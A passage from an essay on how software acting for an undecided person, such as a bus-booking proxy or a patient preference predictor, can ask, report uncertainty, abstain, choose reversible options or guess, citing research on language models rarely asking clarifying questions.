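| Ask | The person can answer in time | Her attention, and perhaps an answer made up on the spot |
| Report the uncertainty | Someone else makes the final decision | That person still has to decide |
| Abstain | Someone else can decide, or waiting is safe | A burden on others, or a default that nobody chose |
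| Choose the reversible option | One choice leaves the other open | The price of keeping it open |
| Randomise | Either choice is acceptable | More mistakes if she does have a preference |
| Pick the likeliest answer | Always | Her indecision disappears |

Asking the person is usually best if she is available and the choice matters enough to interrupt her, but language models seldom ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when simply given the questions, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

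The gap is real, but the models may not actually know which questions are ambiguous. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones without understanding them. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that look helpful over clarifying questions, which is consistent with the low scores that language-model judges gave to replies asking users what they meant.

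Their test covers factual ambiguity, not preferences. Someone who asks about Annie normally knows which film she means, so one question resolves the ambiguity. One question is also enough for the resident who wants the bus only if it runs on Sundays. A resident who is torn may have no answer to give, and requiring one would be equivalent to a forced choice. The program should let her say that she can't decide, and ask whether she wants more information, more time or somebody else to choose.

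Models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant background text. Nobody seems to have tested whether this carries over to preferences, but if it does, a proxy with a long file on its user might ask her less often even when the file doesn't settle the question.

Patients usually need to be asked about their preferences before they lose the ability to answer. *A review of paper-based advance care planning aids* found that six of the ten aids that discussed choosing a surrogate let patients state how much freedom the surrogate should have. Someone with no view about ventilators can still answer that question. Such answers seem fairly stable in at least one setting. In *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, 71% of people who had discussed the issue in depth said a month later that they would still give their surrogate leeway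 over a risky gene-transfer study.

If the program can't ask, it can report its uncertainty to whoever decides, but one percentage isn't enough. Suppose it estimates a 45% chance that the father would want antibiotics, a 25% chance that he would refuse them and a 30% chance that he had no settled view. A yes-or-no format would leave out the last possibility and show 64% in favour. His daughter might reasonably act on that figure, but if she saw all three estimates, she would know that she may have to consider his interests instead of his wishes.

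If the program abstains, the whole decision falls to the surrogate. That is appropriate if the patient wanted the surrogate to decide, but many surrogates find such decisions distressing, and some patients have no surrogate. When nobody can say what a patient would want, doctors normally attempt resuscitation, so abstaining has the same effect as choosing treatment.

A reversible option can be better than the one a person would most likely choose. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a patient would refuse a ventilator. If doctors start it against her wishes, she receives unwanted treatment until they withdraw it. If they withhold it against her wishes, she dies. With a loss of 1 for the first mistake and 5 for the second, the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for starting the ventilator and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for withholding it. Withholding becomes the better choice only when the chance of refusal exceeds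 83%.

The weights are invented, and a patient who dreads being kept alive by machines would choose different ones. But the calculation gives a reason to start treatment when a patient may soon recover enough to be asked, as some patients with delirium or injuries do. The case is weaker if she is unlikely to recover, because treatment is then a greater burden on her and doctors will probably learn nothing more about what she wants.

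Choosing at random for an undecided person makes sense if she is indifferent or has said that she would accept a draw. Some people think a coin flip is fair, but a program's designers can't assume that she does. Randomising is a poor response when the program merely lacks the information to tell which answer she would give, because always choosing her likelier answer is right more often.

The remaining option is for the software to give the most likely answer, which is often good enough for small decisions and sometimes unavoidable in emergencies. How much harm this does depends on how easily others can overrule it. Funer and Hempeler describe Rid and Wendler's proposal that a patient preference predictor could serve as an aid to discussion, as a default that holds unless a surrogate objects, or as a stronger default that only a compelling reason can override. A 55% prediction about someone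 who may never have made up her mind could reasonably start a discussion, but it shouldn't be a strong default.

The program should also record that its choice was a guess. If it books the bus for an undecided resident and logs "bus" as her choice, the next model trained on that log will learn a preference she never had.
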